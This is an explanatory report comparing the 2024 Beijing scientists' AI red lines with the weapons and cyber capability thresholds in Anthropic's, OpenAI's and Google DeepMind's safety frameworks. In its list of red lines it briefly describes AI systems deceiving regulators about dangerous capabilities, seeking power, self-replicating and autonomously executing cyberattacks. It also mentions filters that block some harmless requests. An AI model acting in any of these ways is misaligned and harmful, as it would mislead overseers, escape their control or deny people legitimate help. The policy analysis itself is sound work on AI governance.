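# Scientists' red lines on weapons and cyberattacks compared with AI developers' capability thresholds

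## What are the Beijing red lines and the developers' capability thresholds?

In March 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and proposed red lines for artificial intelligence (AI), which are limits that no AI system should ever cross. They offered these as a basis for international rules. One red line concerns help with weapons of mass destruction, and another concerns cyberattacks. The companies that build the most advanced AI models address much the same dangers in their safety policies, which set capability thresholds. These are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards.

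The World Economic Forum (2025), citing the Beijing text, described red lines as specific boundaries for AI systems, covering both harmful uses by people and harmful behaviour by the systems themselves. Of the lines compared here, the weapons line falls under the first kind because it concerns help that a system gives to people, and the cyberattack line falls under the second because it concerns what a system can do autonomously.

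### The Beijing meeting

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings between leading scientists from China, the West and elsewhere. Four computer scientists convened the first in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Four more meetings had followed by 2026, in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*.

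The Beijing dialogue, the second in the series, took place on 10 and 11 March 2024. Its hosts were the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Safe AI Forum, then a project of the research organisation FAR.AI. FAR.AI described the event in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). On the first day, the participants discussed technical research and possible regulation, and agreed on a statement. On the second day, they presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and to chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.ai. According to the hosts, the officials "expressed enthusiasm", which is much weaker than a commitment.

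*AI Safety in China* (2024), a newsletter from Concordia AI, counted 24 signers. The organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, labels 25 people as Beijing signatories, including two Safe AI Forum staff. Most of the signers are academics. Bengio, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Others, such as Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Gillian Hadfield, then at the University of Toronto, work on governance. A few came from Chinese industry: Zhang Peng, chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI; Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok; and Tian Tian, chief executive of RealAI. *AI Safety in China* noted that Zhang Peng and Li Hang had not previously voiced major concerns about the risks of advanced AI.

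Several of the Chinese signers are close to their government. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, described Fu Ying as a former vice minister of foreign affairs and Xue Lan as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. Both of them, along with Yao, later became leading figures in CnAISDA, a coalition of Chinese AI institutions that represents the country abroad and advises its government. So the Chinese half of the list has some political weight, even though nobody signed a treaty. On the Western side there is a gap that matters for the comparison. Nobody on the organisers' list of Beijing signers has a post at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, the three developers whose thresholds are at issue. (An Anthropic researcher, Sam Bowman, did sign the statement from the next dialogue, in Venice.)

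The Beijing statement has no legal force. AI Safety in China pointed out that it "lacks binding requirements", and that Zhipu AI and ByteDance therefore did not commit to any concrete safety measures when their people signed. Its signers mainly asked governments to turn the red lines into domestic regulation and international agreements.

### The five red lines

In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the signers listed five red lines and described the list as non-exhaustive. Three of them concern human control over AI:

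- Autonomous replication or improvement: no system should copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and assist.
- Power seeking: no system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- Deception: no system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

The red line on deception protects the others, because a regulator learns little from testing a system for a dangerous ability if the system can hide it.

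The signers wanted no AI system to "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". In the same red line, they ruled out violations of the two treaties that outlaw biological and chemical weapons. They also ruled out any system "able to autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm".

The scope of the red lines depends heavily on three words: "substantially", "autonomously" and "serious". FAR.AI left out all three when it summarised the statement as a call to prohibit systems that enable people to build weapons of mass destruction and conduct cyberattacks. On that reading, a chatbot that drafted one fraudulent e-mail for a hacker might already be over the line, which the signers can hardly have meant. But the signers did not define the words or give a figure for any of them. They called for methods to "operationalize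 these red lines" before there was a real risk that a system would cross one, and they put the burden of proof on developers to show convincingly that their systems will not.

### Safety frameworks and the if-then idea

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on the most serious risks from its models. The basic idea is that if a model has a certain capability, certain safeguards must be in place. Google DeepMind, for example, says it identifies in advance the capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm, tests its models throughout their life to detect whether they have reached such a level, and keeps a plan ready for when they do.

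With this approach, a company does not have to predict the year in which models become dangerous, or burden weak models with precautions that only strong ones need. Outsiders can compare what the company does with what it wrote down before a particular product was waiting for release. The drawback is that the approach works only if somebody can tell when a model has reached the specified level, and in practice that is usually the developer.

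In its *System Card* (2026), the September report on the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the underlying model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts a team would need to make a new one. It held this judgement "with some uncertainty". Anthropic then released the model to the public with the biological safeguards it had already built for a predecessor. Developers' frameworks are meant to allow the sale of a model that reaches a capability threshold, provided it has the right safeguards, whereas the Beijing signers wrote of things that no AI system should do or be able to do.

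The comparison covers three frameworks: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These developers are best known for their Claude, GPT and Gemini models, respectively.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has changed most often. The company published five versions between February and July 2026 alone, and Anthropic (2026) keeps a public record of the changes. Some were small, but the February version was a complete rewrite. In it, Anthropic separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry, so in effect the policy now has two sets of responses for each threshold. Anthropic said it could not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone. In May, the company also reworded its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

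OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has been more stable. OpenAI (2023) introduced it as a beta version, and the second version still applies. In May 2026 the company added a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. In it, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The company was still using the Preparedness Framework that August, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the higher of the framework's two cyber capability levels.

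Google DeepMind was the third frontier company to adopt a framework, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The newest version, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), added a stricter security standard against misuse, a section on governance and a glossary. The commentary describes this version as an improvement that still relies on the company's internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

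| Framework | First version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 19 September 2023 | Version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | 18 December 2023 (beta) | Version 2, 15 April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 17 May 2024 | Version 3.1, 17 April 2026 |

Two of the three frameworks are older than the Beijing statement, and the third followed it by about two months. The companies have repeatedly revised their frameworks since then, while the statement the scientists signed in March 2024 remains unchanged. This makes the red lines easier to cite, but they have not been updated to reflect what testers have learned since. The frameworks are also only loosely binding, since Anthropic calls its policy voluntary and each company can amend its own text.

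### Uplift, baseline, dual use and safeguards

The developers' thresholds for weapons depend on a few terms, which an invented example can explain. A biology graduate wants to carry out a difficult laboratory procedure that vaccine makers use every day. She succeeds in three attempts out of ten with textbooks and a search engine, and in six out of ten when an AI model also advises her. The textbooks and search engine are the baseline, meaning the tools she would have had anyway. The uplift is the improvement from adding the model, here three more successes in ten attempts.

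The size of the uplift depends on the baseline. If an AI model from 2023 would already have brought her to five successes, the new model adds only one. When testers compare each new model with the one before it, every step may look small, and no single model may seem to "substantially" increase anything, even though the steps add up to a large increase. A fixed baseline avoids this problem. For its threshold on new weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a baseline in which people have only the best AI models of 2023.

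The graduate's procedure is also dual-use if both a vaccine maker and a weapon maker would need it. Dual use is the main reason developers cannot simply delete dangerous knowledge from their models, since much of it is also useful. Instead, they use safeguards, which are measures that keep people from misusing or stealing a capability. These include training a model to refuse certain requests, monitoring what users do, limiting who gets access, and protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system).

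Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on one model. Fable is available to anyone and has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations with a beneficial purpose in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply for access to Mythos. In the example, the graduate working at home might find that Fable will not help with her procedure, while a vaccine laboratory could apply for the version that does. The model's capabilities are the same in both cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the filters on the earlier Fable 5.1 would continue to block some harmless requests out of caution.

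A capability threshold refers to what a model could do without safeguards. The red lines are less clear about whether safeguards count. The cyberattack line refers to what a system is "able" to do, which seems to mean the same thing. The weapons line refers to an increase in what people can do, and one could argue that a model that reliably refuses to help does not cause such an increase.

### How much harm each side has in mind

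OpenAI's framework exists to prevent severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

Anthropic deliberately sets no figure for "catastrophic risk", its general term for the most severe harms that advanced AI might cause. Its examples are existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It says that it uses the term in its plain meaning and addresses statutory definitions, such as the one in California's SB 53, in separate documents. For new chemical and biological weapons, its benchmark is events with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. The pandemic killed millions, so this is far above OpenAI's minimum. For known weapons, Anthropic requires only a "serious potential for catastrophic damages" and leaves readers to decide what counts.

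Google DeepMind says it aims to address "severe risks" that may arise from its models' high-impact capabilities. The phrase resembles OpenAI's, but the sentence that introduces it gives no number of victims or sum of money, so the two companies may not mean the same amount of harm.

The Beijing signers began their statement with risks of the same order, "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes", but not all of their red lines require harm on that scale. The weapons line indicates scale through the type of weapon and sets no minimum number of victims. The cyberattack line starts at "serious financial losses". An attack that cost one company 50 million dollars would surely be a serious loss to that company, but it would be thousands of times smaller than the economic damage in OpenAI's definition. Read literally, the scientists' line on cyberattacks is therefore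 one that a system could cross long before it could do harm on the scale that OpenAI's framework targets.

Comparing the lines involves looking at the amount of harm, which weapons and attacks each text includes, whose abilities count, and what a developer or government must do once a model reaches the line. A prohibition and a call for safeguards may lead to very different decisions about the same model. A line is also of little use unless someone can test whether a model has reached it.

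## Do the weapons red line and the developers' weapons thresholds cover the same ground?

The Beijing red line and the developers' thresholds overlap only in part. Both cover biological and chemical weapons that could kill very large numbers of people. The red line also covers nuclear weapons and help to governments, which the developers' thresholds mostly leave out. The red line refers to designing a weapon, while the developers assess whether somebody could make one and, in some cases, release it. The red line also includes a clause on two treaties that is hard to apply to an AI system.

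### What the signers wrote

The IDAIS weapons red line rules out AI systems that "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". It also rules out violations of the biological or chemical weapons convention.

"Substantially" can refer to a ratio or to a difference. If AI raised the share of amateurs who could design a certain weapon from one in 10,000 to ten in 10,000, their chances would rise tenfold, but by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If it raised a government laboratory's chance of success from 80 to 90 per cent, that would be a gain of ten percentage points, but only an eighth more than before. Which group would worry a regulator more therefore depends on the measure used. The signers specified neither a measure nor a baseline for the increase.

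The word "actors" has no qualifier, so it covers a lone graduate, a terrorist group and a government, including the governments of the United States and China, two of the five states whose nuclear arsenals the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. A model that substantially improved an American or Chinese warhead design would therefore cross the line. It seems unlikely that either government would accept this as an international rule, and the signers may not have had it in mind. The scientists' later concerns are closer to those of the developers. According to Tsinghua University, they used their 2026 London declaration to call on states to recognise the spread of biological misuse capabilities as a common threat, and to warn about cyberattacks by non-state actors with minimal technical capacity.

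"Design" is the narrowest word in the sentence. Someone who wants to make a known agent has little to design, because others have already done that work. The hard part is getting the materials and succeeding in the laboratory, and the design clause includes neither. The organisers seem to have meant more than design, because their summary of the statement on *International Dialogues on AI Safety* refers to systems that enable "building" such weapons. The difference matters for the comparison because the developers' lower thresholds begin at making a known agent.

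The signers also left "weapons of mass destruction" undefined. A United Nations commission gave the usual diplomatic definition in 1948: atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapons with comparable destructive effect. Under that definition, the red line includes nuclear and radiological weapons. American criminal law defines the phrase much more broadly, to include even an ordinary bomb.

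### The two conventions and why the treaty clause is odd

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. In Article I, each member state promises never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no medical, protective or other peaceful justification. The article also bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. Under Article III, a member state may not transfer any of these things to anyone, or assist, encourage or induce any state, group of states or international organisation to make or acquire them.

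The first article of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, is wider. A member state promises never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, or make military preparations to use them. It also promises not to help anyone, in any way, to do what the treaty forbids its members to do. "Anyone" includes private persons, so this provision comes closer than any other in Articles I and III to a rule about an AI system that helps its users.

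The Beijing signers did not make clear who might violate these conventions. Their wording could mean that no AI system should itself violate them, or that no AI system should substantially increase the ability of actors to violate them. Neither reading works well literally, because only states can join the conventions and only members can violate them. An AI system or a terrorist cannot violate the Chemical Weapons Convention, and neither can North Korea, which never joined. Both conventions apply to private individuals indirectly, by requiring member states to outlaw the prohibited conduct at home.

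Rules about purpose are also hard to apply when testing an AI model. Under both treaties, the same culture or chemical can be lawful in a vaccine laboratory and unlawful in a weapons programme. An inspector can form a view of a programme's purpose from the quantities involved, the secrecy and the people in charge. Someone testing a model before release can find out whether its help works, but not what future users will want it for. A company can apply a rule about purpose more easily when monitoring its customers, because it can at least see what each user has been asking for.

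The treaties also set no minimum scale. A state that keeps even one gram of an agent with no peaceful justification violates them. This makes sense for disarmament, because any permitted amount would make cheating easier to hide. It fits poorly in a list of red lines meant to prevent catastrophe, because it includes very small harms.

The most sensible interpretation is probably that no AI system should substantially help anyone do what the conventions forbid states to do. Under this interpretation, the clause extends the red line from the design of biological and chemical weapons to their production and stockpiling, and to the use of chemical weapons. An older treaty, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, bans the use of biological weapons, and members of the 1972 convention regard it as covered there too. The signers added no such clause for nuclear weapons, so the red line covers only their design.

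### How Anthropic defines its thresholds

Anthropic has separate thresholds for known weapons and new ones. A model reaches the non-novel threshold if it can "significantly help" individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate STEM degree, create or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons. The weapons must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

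Anthropic's threshold joins making and deploying a weapon with "and", so on a strict reading, a model that could guide a graduate through the laboratory work but could not help her release the result would stay below it. The word "obtain" widens the threshold to include stealing or buying a weapon. Anthropic doesn't give a baseline for "significantly".

A model reaches the novel threshold, by contrast, if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to new chemical and biological weapons with potential for catastrophic harm. Anthropic explains that the model would let a well-resourced team do everything from designing the agent to deploying it, without having to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists. In footnotes, Anthropic suggests that such a team might have millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from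 top international programmes, and that there might be hundreds of these specialists worldwide. The 2023 baseline and the COVID-19 benchmark both belong to this threshold.

This is the most specific of the weapons definitions, because an examiner knows what kind of team to consider and which specialist it lacks. It is also demanding, since a model that made the team twice as fast would not reach the threshold if the team still needed the specialist.

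The wording dates from 26 May 2026, when Anthropic revised the novel threshold in version 3.3 of its policy and left the non-novel one unchanged. Anthropic wrote in its record of changes that the aim was to "better track the threat model of concern" (a threat model is an account of how a particular harm could come about). It published a marked-up copy of the new version but did not explain the change further in the record. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it cannot yet specify in great detail, in advance, which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

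### How OpenAI defines High and Critical

OpenAI also separates known threats from new ones. It rates a model High in the biological and chemical category if the model can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. Counterfactual assistance means uplift, measured against a baseline of unlimited access to the tools of 2021. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Anthropic describes much the same person but does not require the background to be relevant to the weapon.

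OpenAI says it fears that a High model would make terror attacks by non-state actors using known kinds of threat more likely and more frequent, but it does not say how many novices the model has to enable. A critic objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the wording could mean 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them. If a million people had the necessary background, that would be anywhere from a hundred to a million potential attackers. The objection is fair, and it also applies to Anthropic's phrase "significantly help".

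A model reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in Class A of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which covers very deadly agents that spread easily. A model also reaches Critical if, when connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or new biological threat "without human intervention". OpenAI expects that millions of people could die if the ability to create a new threat of Class A severity spread.

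OpenAI's route without human intervention has no counterpart in Anthropic's chemical and biological thresholds or in the Beijing weapons line, which all concern models helping people. It also includes regulated agents, so a well-known pathogen would count if the model did all the work. It does not cover chemical threats. OpenAI says it prioritizes biological tests because biological threats are potentially more severe, and that it will use these tests as indicators for the whole category. This seems reasonable as long as skills in biology and chemistry rise together, but a model that was unusually good at chemistry alone might escape notice for a while.

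OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* later kept both definitions, calling them tier 2 and tier 3, and added examples. At tier 2, a model gives accurate, detailed help that is similar to a conversation with a subject-matter expert and that a non-specialist would struggle to find on the open internet. Tier 1, which is below High, already includes step-by-step guidance with specific parameters. So OpenAI considers a model High only if its help is good enough for a novice to achieve a real result, not merely because it can produce instructions.

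### How Google DeepMind defines its levels

Google DeepMind uses a single Critical Capability Level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. A model reaches CBRN uplift level 1 if it gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios" that results in additional expected harm at severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

Version 3.1 of the framework added a lower level, called a Tracked Capability Level. The actors and scenarios are the same, but the result is a material risk of attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm". Google DeepMind puts no figure on this lower degree of harm either, and it does not describe the reference scenarios. In explaining how well the model weights need protecting, the company says that those who would gain most from the uplift are unlikely to threaten the weights at the level of OC3 groups,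 which are roughly criminal hacking syndicates and insiders on a scale by the research organisation RAND. It therefore seems to have in mind people who are less able to break into computers than organised cybercriminals are.

In risk analysis, expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. If *p*₀ is the yearly probability of an attack without the model, *p*₁ the probability with it, and *H* the number of deaths, the additional expected harm is (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *H*. For example, if an attack would kill 100,000 people and a model raises its yearly probability from one in a thousand to two in a thousand, the additional expected harm is 0.001 × 100,000, or 100 deaths a year.

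Whether this model has reached the level depends on what "at severe scale" refers to. If it refers to the attack itself, 100,000 deaths surely qualify, but if it refers to the expected harm, 100 deaths a year may not. The first reading fits better with the lower level, which Google DeepMind defines by the harm an attack could cause. Either way, somebody has to estimate the two probabilities from very few past attacks.

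### Actors, weapons and baselines side by side

| Line or threshold | Actor | Weapons | Stage of the work | Baseline | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS weapons red line | Anyone, states included | Weapons of mass destruction, nuclear included, and what the two conventions ban | Design; for biological and chemical weapons also what the conventions forbid | None given | No figure |
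| Anthropic, non-novel | People with a basic technical background | Chemical and biological | Making or obtaining, and deploying | None given | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| Anthropic, novel | A well-resourced team that lacks a world-leading specialist | New chemical and biological | Design to deployment | Best AI models of 2023, as an example | COVID-19 or worse |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Known biological and chemical | Creation | Tools of 2021 | No figure in the definition; the framework is about thousands of dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
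| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or the model alone | New threats; for the model alone, regulated or new biological ones | Development, or the full engineering or synthesis cycle | None in the definition | For new threats, comparable to a CDC Class A agent |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Low to medium resourced actors | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Development, preparation or execution | No generative AI | Severe, no figure |
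| Google DeepMind, Tracked Capability Level | Low to medium resourced actors | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Development, preparation or execution | No generative AI | Significant but not severe, no figure |

The baselines can give quite different measures of uplift, even though they look similar. In a hypothetical test, novices attempt a difficult but harmless laboratory task. With the tools of 2021, 10 per cent succeed. With the tools of 2026 but no generative AI, 13 per cent succeed, because equipment and online courses have improved. With the best AI models of 2023, 25 per cent succeed, and with a new model, 40 per cent. The new model's uplift is then 30 percentage points by OpenAI's baseline, 27 by Google DeepMind's, and 15 by the one Anthropic suggests for new weapons. If a company had decided that 20 points were "meaningful", the uplift would qualify by the first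 two baselines but not by the third.

The passage of time will also affect the baselines differently. OpenAI's is fixed in 2021, so a careless examiner will credit the model with every other improvement since then, such as cheaper equipment. Google DeepMind's can include newer technology except generative AI, which better isolates AI's contribution. But a comparison with that baseline counts everything generative AI adds, including what older models already gave people. Anthropic's example includes the AI of 2023 in the baseline and measures what has come since. This is the least strict of the three, although it may make little difference for the novel threshold, since the models of 2023 were far from able to replace a world-leading specialist.

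OpenAI's Critical level has no baseline of its own, but the company tracks a category only if the harm is "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way with existing tools. OpenAI again gives 2021 as an example baseline. The Beijing signers named no baseline, so the wording of their red line allows a developer to compare each model only with the one before.

### Nuclear and radiological weapons

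The developers' frameworks have moved away from nuclear weapons over time. In its first framework, from 2023, OpenAI tracked nuclear and radiological threats in one category with chemical and biological ones. In the second version, from 2025, it made nuclear and radiological threats a research category, which has no High or Critical level. Research categories are for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the company's conditions for tracking, which include a plausible path to the harm and a way to measure the capability.

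OpenAI nonetheless describes the capability as the ability to make a real difference to the creation of a radiological threat, or to enable or significantly speed up the development of, or access to, a nuclear threat "while remaining undetected". If a model had this capability, the company would heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government and take account of the difficulty of handling classified information. The condition of remaining undetected would seem to exclude a state that develops nuclear weapons openly, as the recognised nuclear powers do.

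In the later document, OpenAI gave its reasons. The information and expertise needed to build a working nuclear weapon are extensive and classified, and there are physical barriers such as access to fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion) and specialised equipment. The company concluded that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It said it would keep researching threat models and talk to national security bodies about how to assess the risk.

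That is a convincing explanation of why a private company cannot test for this properly. A tester needs to know the right answers, and here they are secret. The physical barriers also weaken the case for a red line on design. If fissile material is the main obstacle, a better design does little for a group that has none, though it does more for a state that already has the material. The reasons are much weaker for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion and so need no fissile material. OpenAI nevertheless keeps radiological and nuclear weapons in the same research category.

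There is also some tension within OpenAI's own documents. The Frontier Governance Framework defines CBRN risk to include nuclear and radiological attacks, from the design of a weapon to its use. It counts a risk as systemic if, for example, a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. However, tiers 2 and 3 name only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI therefore recognises nuclear risk under California and EU law but has no threshold for judging when a model's nuclear capabilities have become dangerous.

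Anthropic once had wider thresholds. In October 2024, one of its two key thresholds concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. Anthropic records that in March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially improve the "development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs" in the same four fields. Of the three developers' thresholds, this one came closest to the Beijing line because it covered both nuclear weapons and help to governments.

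The present policy has neither. Both weapons thresholds are now limited to chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic gives no reason in the policy for the omission. Nuclear work might still fall under a different threshold, on automated research, which covers AI that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that matter for international security, such as weapons development. For now, though, Anthropic evaluates only AI research here, partly because it is easier to assess, so a model that was excellent at weapons physics but mediocre at AI research would not trigger any threshold.

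Only Google DeepMind still includes nuclear and radiological weapons in a working threshold. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in one short definition and does not explain how a nuclear scenario would differ from a biological one.

### Four cases

Hypothetical cases show the differences most clearly. In each case, a model without safeguards gives effective help. The red line and the developers' thresholds agree most closely when the model helps a novice with a known agent or an expert team with a new one, although the wording leaves gaps even there. They differ when the model helps with a state's nuclear programme or a small poisoning.

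**A novice makes a known agent.** A graduate with a science degree uses the model to produce and release a known biological agent that could kill thousands. OpenAI would rate the model High if the graduate could not have done this with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic would place it over the non-novel threshold, because the model helps with release as well as production and the damage could be catastrophic. Google DeepMind would probably place it at CBRN uplift level 1, or at the lower level if it considered the likely harm significant rather than severe.

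It is unclear whether the Beijing line covers this case, which is the central one for the developers. The graduate designs nothing, so the design clause does not clearly apply. The treaty clause applies if it forbids help with conduct that the conventions forbid to states. It does not apply if it concerns only actual violations, since the graduate is not a state. The signers would no doubt want this model to be over the line, and the organisers' word "building" supports that reading, but a company's lawyer could argue from the text that it is not.

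**An expert team designs a new agent.** A team of recent PhDs with several million dollars uses the model to design and prepare an agent that does not exist in nature and could cause a pandemic. The red line's design clause clearly covers this case. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons also covers it if the model replaces a specialist the team would otherwise have needed. OpenAI would consider the model Critical if it enabled an expert to do something on this scale. Google DeepMind has no separate level for new agents, and its assessment would depend on whether a team with millions of dollars still counts as "medium resourced".

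Suppose instead that the team includes a world-leading specialist from the start, who could have designed the agent in three years without the model and does it in one with it. The model has very probably increased her ability "substantially", so it crosses the red line. It has not replaced missing expertise, so this case gives Anthropic no grounds for placing it over the novel threshold. Nor has it clearly "enabled" an expert, in OpenAI's word, to do what she could not do before. The red line is stricter here because it covers acceleration, while the two companies' thresholds concern work that would not be possible without the model. Saving two years on a pandemic weapon is serious, so the scientists' wording seems better on this point.

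**A state gets help with a nuclear design.** A government that already has fissile material uses the model to improve the design of a warhead. The Beijing line clearly covers this, since the government is an actor, the warhead is a weapon of mass destruction and the work is design. Neither of Anthropic's weapons thresholds applies. OpenAI has no High or Critical level for it, and even its research category may not apply if the programme is not secret. Google DeepMind includes nuclear threats, but its threshold refers to low to medium resourced actors, and a state with fissile material is hardly one of those.

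So the scientists would prohibit something for which no developer has a clear threshold. The companies can fairly reply that states with nuclear programmes have their own experts and don't need a chatbot's help. That reply is stronger for an established nuclear power than for a government whose programme is at an early stage. Anthropic's March 2025 threshold might have covered early-stage programmes.

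Suppose a man with some chemistry training uses the model to make enough of a known toxin to kill a relative. The biological and chemical weapons conventions both cover toxins, and neither sets a minimum quantity. If the treaty clause forbids helping anyone do what states may not do, and the model's help was substantial, then the model has crossed the Beijing line. The design clause does not apply, because the man designed nothing and one dose of poison is not a weapon of mass destruction in any ordinary sense.

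The US Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Prosecutors had used the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention to charge a woman who spread irritant chemicals on a rival's door and car, giving the rival a minor burn on her thumb. The Court held that the statute did not cover such a local crime, and saw no need to decide how far the convention itself extends. The judges found it difficult to apply the treaty's language to a small crime even with the full facts of the case. A developer would have to apply that language to a model before anyone had used it.

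The poisoning is far less harmful than the events Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks are meant to prevent, and it falls below the 50 deaths in OpenAI's newer document. OpenAI's definition of High includes no number of victims, so read very literally it might cover the poisoning, but the company describes the associated risk as terror attacks. Google DeepMind's lower level is harder to judge because "significant" harm has no stated minimum. A developer would still have reason to study such a crime closely, because a model that can guide one poisoner may also be able to guide someone with larger plans. Google DeepMind says it uses such incidents, along with test results, to assess what its models can do.

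## Do the cyberattack red line and the developers' cyber thresholds cover the same ground?

A model that could autonomously extort money from one badly protected company would cross the Beijing red line on cyberattacks but might not reach any developer's threshold. A model that only made skilled hackers much faster could reach Google DeepMind's threshold, and perhaps the lower of OpenAI's two, without crossing the red line. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold.

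### What counts under the red line

The IDAIS signers ruled out any system "able to autonomously execute cyberattacks" that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. Because they wrote "able to", a system can cross this line without attacking anyone, whereas their line on power seeking concerns actions that a system takes. They also wanted governments to keep "developed or deployed systems" from breaching the lines, so the cyberattack line covers models that are never deployed.

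The signers did not say what a system needs to count as "able". A language model on its own only produces text and needs other software to run commands or reach a network. They also did not say how often an attack has to succeed. They wrote "consistently" in the red line on deception but not here, so occasional success may be enough. That would be sensible, because an attacker can easily try many targets. If a model breaks into one target in a hundred, and the attempts are independent, its chance of breaking into at least one of 500 targets is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent.

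"Autonomously" modifies "execute", which suggests that it doesn't matter who wanted the attack. The red line seems to cover a model that carries out an attack after a criminal names the victim, as well as one that attacks without being asked. It is less clear how much human help would keep a system from crossing the red line. If one click by a person were enough, a developer could avoid the red line very easily, and the signers can hardly have meant that.

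The signers left help to a human attacker out of the cyberattack red line. Their statement mentions assistance only for weapons, under the heading "Assisting Weapon Development", while the heading for this line is simply "Cyberattacks". FAR.AI's summary loses this distinction by referring to systems that enable people to conduct cyberattacks, which would include a model that taught a novice to break into a company. Under the signers' wording, that model would cross the line only if it could also carry out the attack itself. The signers may have had a good reason to leave out help, since almost any model that helps programmers also helps hackers a little, and a ban on such help would be hard to enforce without restricting ordinary programming. By 2026, though, their London declaration showed that the scientists were also worried about human attackers.

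The harm clause leaves the most room for argument. The signers did not say whether a loss has to be serious for the victim or for society, and a loss of $40,000 could close a bakery but barely affect a large bank. "Equivalent harm" presumably includes a hospital turning patients away because its computers are down. It is less clear whether it includes a system secretly copying a government's secret files for a year, since that might cause no measurable financial loss and nobody has set a way to value secrets in dollars.

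The red line also makes no exception for defence. Companies pay security testers to attack their systems and report what they find. A model that could run such a test from start to finish could also attack a company without its consent. Read literally, the red line forbids a tool that many security teams would want.

### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The bottleneck is usually a shortage of skilled labour. OpenAI says a model could remove bottlenecks by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities", which presumably means flaws that are useful in real attacks. OpenAI introduces both with the word "including", so they seem to be examples, and a model might also reach High in some other way.

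One way a model can reach High is by helping people. In late 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* explained High as the ability either to develop working zero-day exploits (programs or techniques that take advantage of a flaw) for remote use against well-defended systems, or to assist meaningfully with complex intrusions. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* likewise reported that High models could "assist" with such work. This explanation covers human attackers more clearly than the framework does, but it is stricter about targets, because "well-defended" sounds more demanding than the framework's "reasonably hardened".

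OpenAI fears that a High model could upset the balance between attackers and defenders by automating existing kinds of attacks and so increasing their volume. Its definition of High therefore doesn't require a new technique or a minimum loss.

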